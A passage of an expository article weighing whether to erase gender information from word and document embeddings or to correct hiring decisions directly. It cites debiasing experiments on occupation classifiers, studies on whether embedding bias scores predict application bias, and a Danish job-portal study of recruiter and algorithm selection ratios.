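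$$L=L_{\text{rebuild}}+\lambda L_{\text{dependence}}$$

Profession accuracy was about 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%. Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56% to 61% at the same level of gender accuracy, and unedited BERT vectors had scored about 80% in earlier studies. So it is possible to hide nearly all the gender information in short biographies with a moderate loss of profession accuracy, which looked doubtful a few years ago. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result because it assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of gender, and a person's occupation isn't.

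Nobody has shown that the same is possible for averaged word2vec vectors of resumes. These methods need thousands of labelled documents, and the biographies are much shorter than resumes.

### From leakage to unfair decisions

The case for removing gender information usually rests on an argument like this:

1. A classifier can recover gender from the vectors.
2. A hiring system that uses the vectors can therefore use gender.
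3. It will use gender.
4. Its decisions will be unfair as a result.
5. Removing the gender information prevents this.

There is strong evidence that classifiers can recover gender from resumes as well as biographies, but not every system can necessarily use what a classifier recovers. After INLP, a neural network could use the gender information in the GloVe vectors, while a linear model could not. The test classifier should therefore be at least as powerful as the hiring system, or it may miss information that the system can use. A more powerful classifier may also find information that the system can't use.

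A trained model tends to use gender if gender helps predict the answers in its training data. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes many reasons why it would help in hiring, including past recruiters' stereotypes and the concentration of women and men in different industries. Leakage alone doesn't prove that a model uses gender. In the balanced Twitter data, a classifier could recover gender from vectors trained to predict mentions, even though gender didn't help with that prediction.

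A recommender that picks the nearest vacancy, as in the Dutch salary test, isn't itself trained, so it can't learn to favor anyone. But every difference between two vectors affects the distance between them, so even a slight gender-related difference in the resumes can change which vacancy is nearest.

### When debiasing made a classifier less fair

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, provide the most direct evidence on whether a trained model uses gender. They trained neural networks to predict occupations from the biographies, using four versions of the input. The first used ordinary GloVe vectors. The second used the same vectors but deleted gendered words from the text, which resembles the document half of word substitution. The third used hard debiasing, and the fourth used "strong debiasing", which also removes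 the gender direction from words like "she" and "he".

After training, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could predict gender from each network's last hidden layer.

| Input | Occupation accuracy | Gender accuracy | Mean gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 66% | 0.069 |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 68% | 0.070 |
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 86% | 0.091 |
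| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 88% | 0.119 |

Networks with more gender information had larger gaps, which supports the claim that models use the gender information available to them. But the comparison covers only four networks, and Prost and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

Hard debiasing made the gap larger, and the researchers' explanation is convincing. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. In ordinary vectors, these words have small and varied gender components, which partly hide the clear signal from "she" or "he". For example, if the gendered words moved a biography's average by 0.03 in the direction of the person's gender, and the neutral words moved it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sign of the total would be wrong for about 27% of people. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' components to zero, which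 would make the sign right for everyone.

Word substitution avoids this problem because it replaces the gendered words. It also does well as a baseline here. Deleting the words reduced the gap as much as strong debiasing did, and the only clear advantage of strong debiasing was 1.3 points of occupation accuracy.

### Do embedding scores predict unfair decisions?

Many debiasing studies report a score such as the Word Embedding Association Test and assume that a lower score will make applications fairer, without testing any decisions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption on hundreds of models. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased by removing some sentences from the training text, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or by moving the finished vectors, for example pushing "she"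 away from "housekeeper" or pulling it closer.

For each embedding, the researchers measured the association score and the bias of an application that used it, either coreference in English or hate speech detection in English or Spanish. They defined bias as a difference in precision or recall between groups. The two measures were moderately correlated in a few conditions, but uncorrelated or negatively correlated in most. The researchers advise engineers to measure bias in the application itself.

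Later work qualifies this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests built from the same words as the applications' bias tests. The correlation was moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar dependence on data for language models. A bias score that had correlated strongly with application bias no longer did when computed on a different dataset ($r^2=0.025$).

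An embedding score can therefore be useful if it covers the same words and kind of text as the application. Bartl and Leavy found lower association scores after neutral rewriting, but those scores cover short lists of words such as "algebra" and "poetry", so they are not evidence that a resume matcher would treat women and men more equally.

### Equal rates and equal chances

People also disagree about what counts as a fair outcome. If a vector is completely independent of gender, any system that uses only that vector will select women and men at equal rates (statistical parity), apart from chance differences. Parity does not ensure that suitable women and suitable men have the same chance of selection, and it can prevent them from having the same chance.

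In the Dutch data, 38.3% of women and 9.7% of men were interested in administrative and secretarial work. Suppose a recommender suggests such jobs to 20% of each gender and is otherwise as accurate as possible. It reaches all of the interested men, along with uninterested men who make up 10.3% of all men, but only $20/38.3\approx52\%$ of the interested women. Parity in recommendation rates therefore produces a gap of 48 points in true positive rates.

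Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that hiding gender does not in general ensure other kinds of fairness, although the two were correlated in their experiments. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee" and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

### Hiding gender from recruiters

Removing personal details can also affect human decisions in unexpected ways. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon studied French firms that had agreed to receive anonymous resumes. These firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when resumes were anonymous. One explanation is that the firms that volunteered were already well disposed towards minorities. Another is that recruiters couldn't make allowances for a candidate's background when they saw a weakness in an anonymous resume. The minorities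 were people from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods, so the result may not apply to gender.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied gender at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 resumes, with names, photos and gender hidden. Since 2023, they have also been able to look at 100 candidates recommended by an algorithm before searching for themselves. Over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies, the researchers computed the ratio

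$$\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{man})}$$

which is 1 when women and men are selected equally often.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who first looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |

The algorithm selected women about 30% less often than men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned from decisions made when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, hiding gender from today's recruiters did not remove the effects of those earlier decisions. They also conclude that people and the algorithm together are fairer than either alone.

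The data support that conclusion only weakly, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations. They may have skipped the recommendations more often in industries where few women were available. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 could therefore come from the vacancies rather than from whether recruiters looked at the recommendations.

The ratio also compares selected candidates with everyone in the database, not just those qualified for the job. If most vacancies were in construction, even an unbiased recruiter would have a low ratio. The mix of vacancies can't be the whole explanation, since men were also overrepresented among contacted candidates in 85% of individual job categories. In some fields dominated by women, including nursing and childcare, recruiters contacted men disproportionately often.

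### Remove the signal or correct the decisions?

A good practical argument for treating leakage as a warning is that the producer of an embedding often can't know who will use it or for what. A customer may train a model on biased past decisions and never check the results. Removing gender information in advance protects against some of these uses, whereas measuring decisions requires access to every system that uses the embedding. Some harm may also be hard to detect until many people have been turned away.

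The alternative is to leave the vectors alone and correct the decisions. An employer with a single hiring system can measure how often the system finds qualified women and qualified men, then change it if the rates differ. This approach addresses the outcome that matters to applicants and doesn't require erasing useful information about their work. But the correction can fail when recruiters choose from the results. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study in which a program gave recruiters lists with equal numbers of women and men. Bias decreased in some professions but persisted in others because the recruiters had strong preferences.

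Whether a system appears fair also depends on the measure used. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) tested a resume ranker with nine altered versions of the data. The ranker passed the checks that auditors are most likely to use, such as how many candidates stayed in the top ten. Unevenness appeared only in measures of rank stability and ranking quality, and part of it was due to the ranker's general performance rather than bias.

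The argument for removal is strongest for vectors that a company releases to others, and weakest for a system whose owner can observe its decisions. That owner can still use a leakage test as an easy way to find out whether closer checks are necessary. If a classifier as powerful as the hiring system can't detect gender information, even among people with the same job, the system is unlikely to be using any. If the classifier can detect some, the owner has to examine the system's decisions to find out whether it matters.

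Both approaches need gender labels, and privacy measures can make these hard to get. Jobindex stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. To check whether the recruiters were treating women and men equally, Kaya and Bogers had to infer the missing labels from first names, and the method produced no label for about 5% of people. If Jobindex had deleted the names as well, Kaya and Bogers couldn't have used this method.
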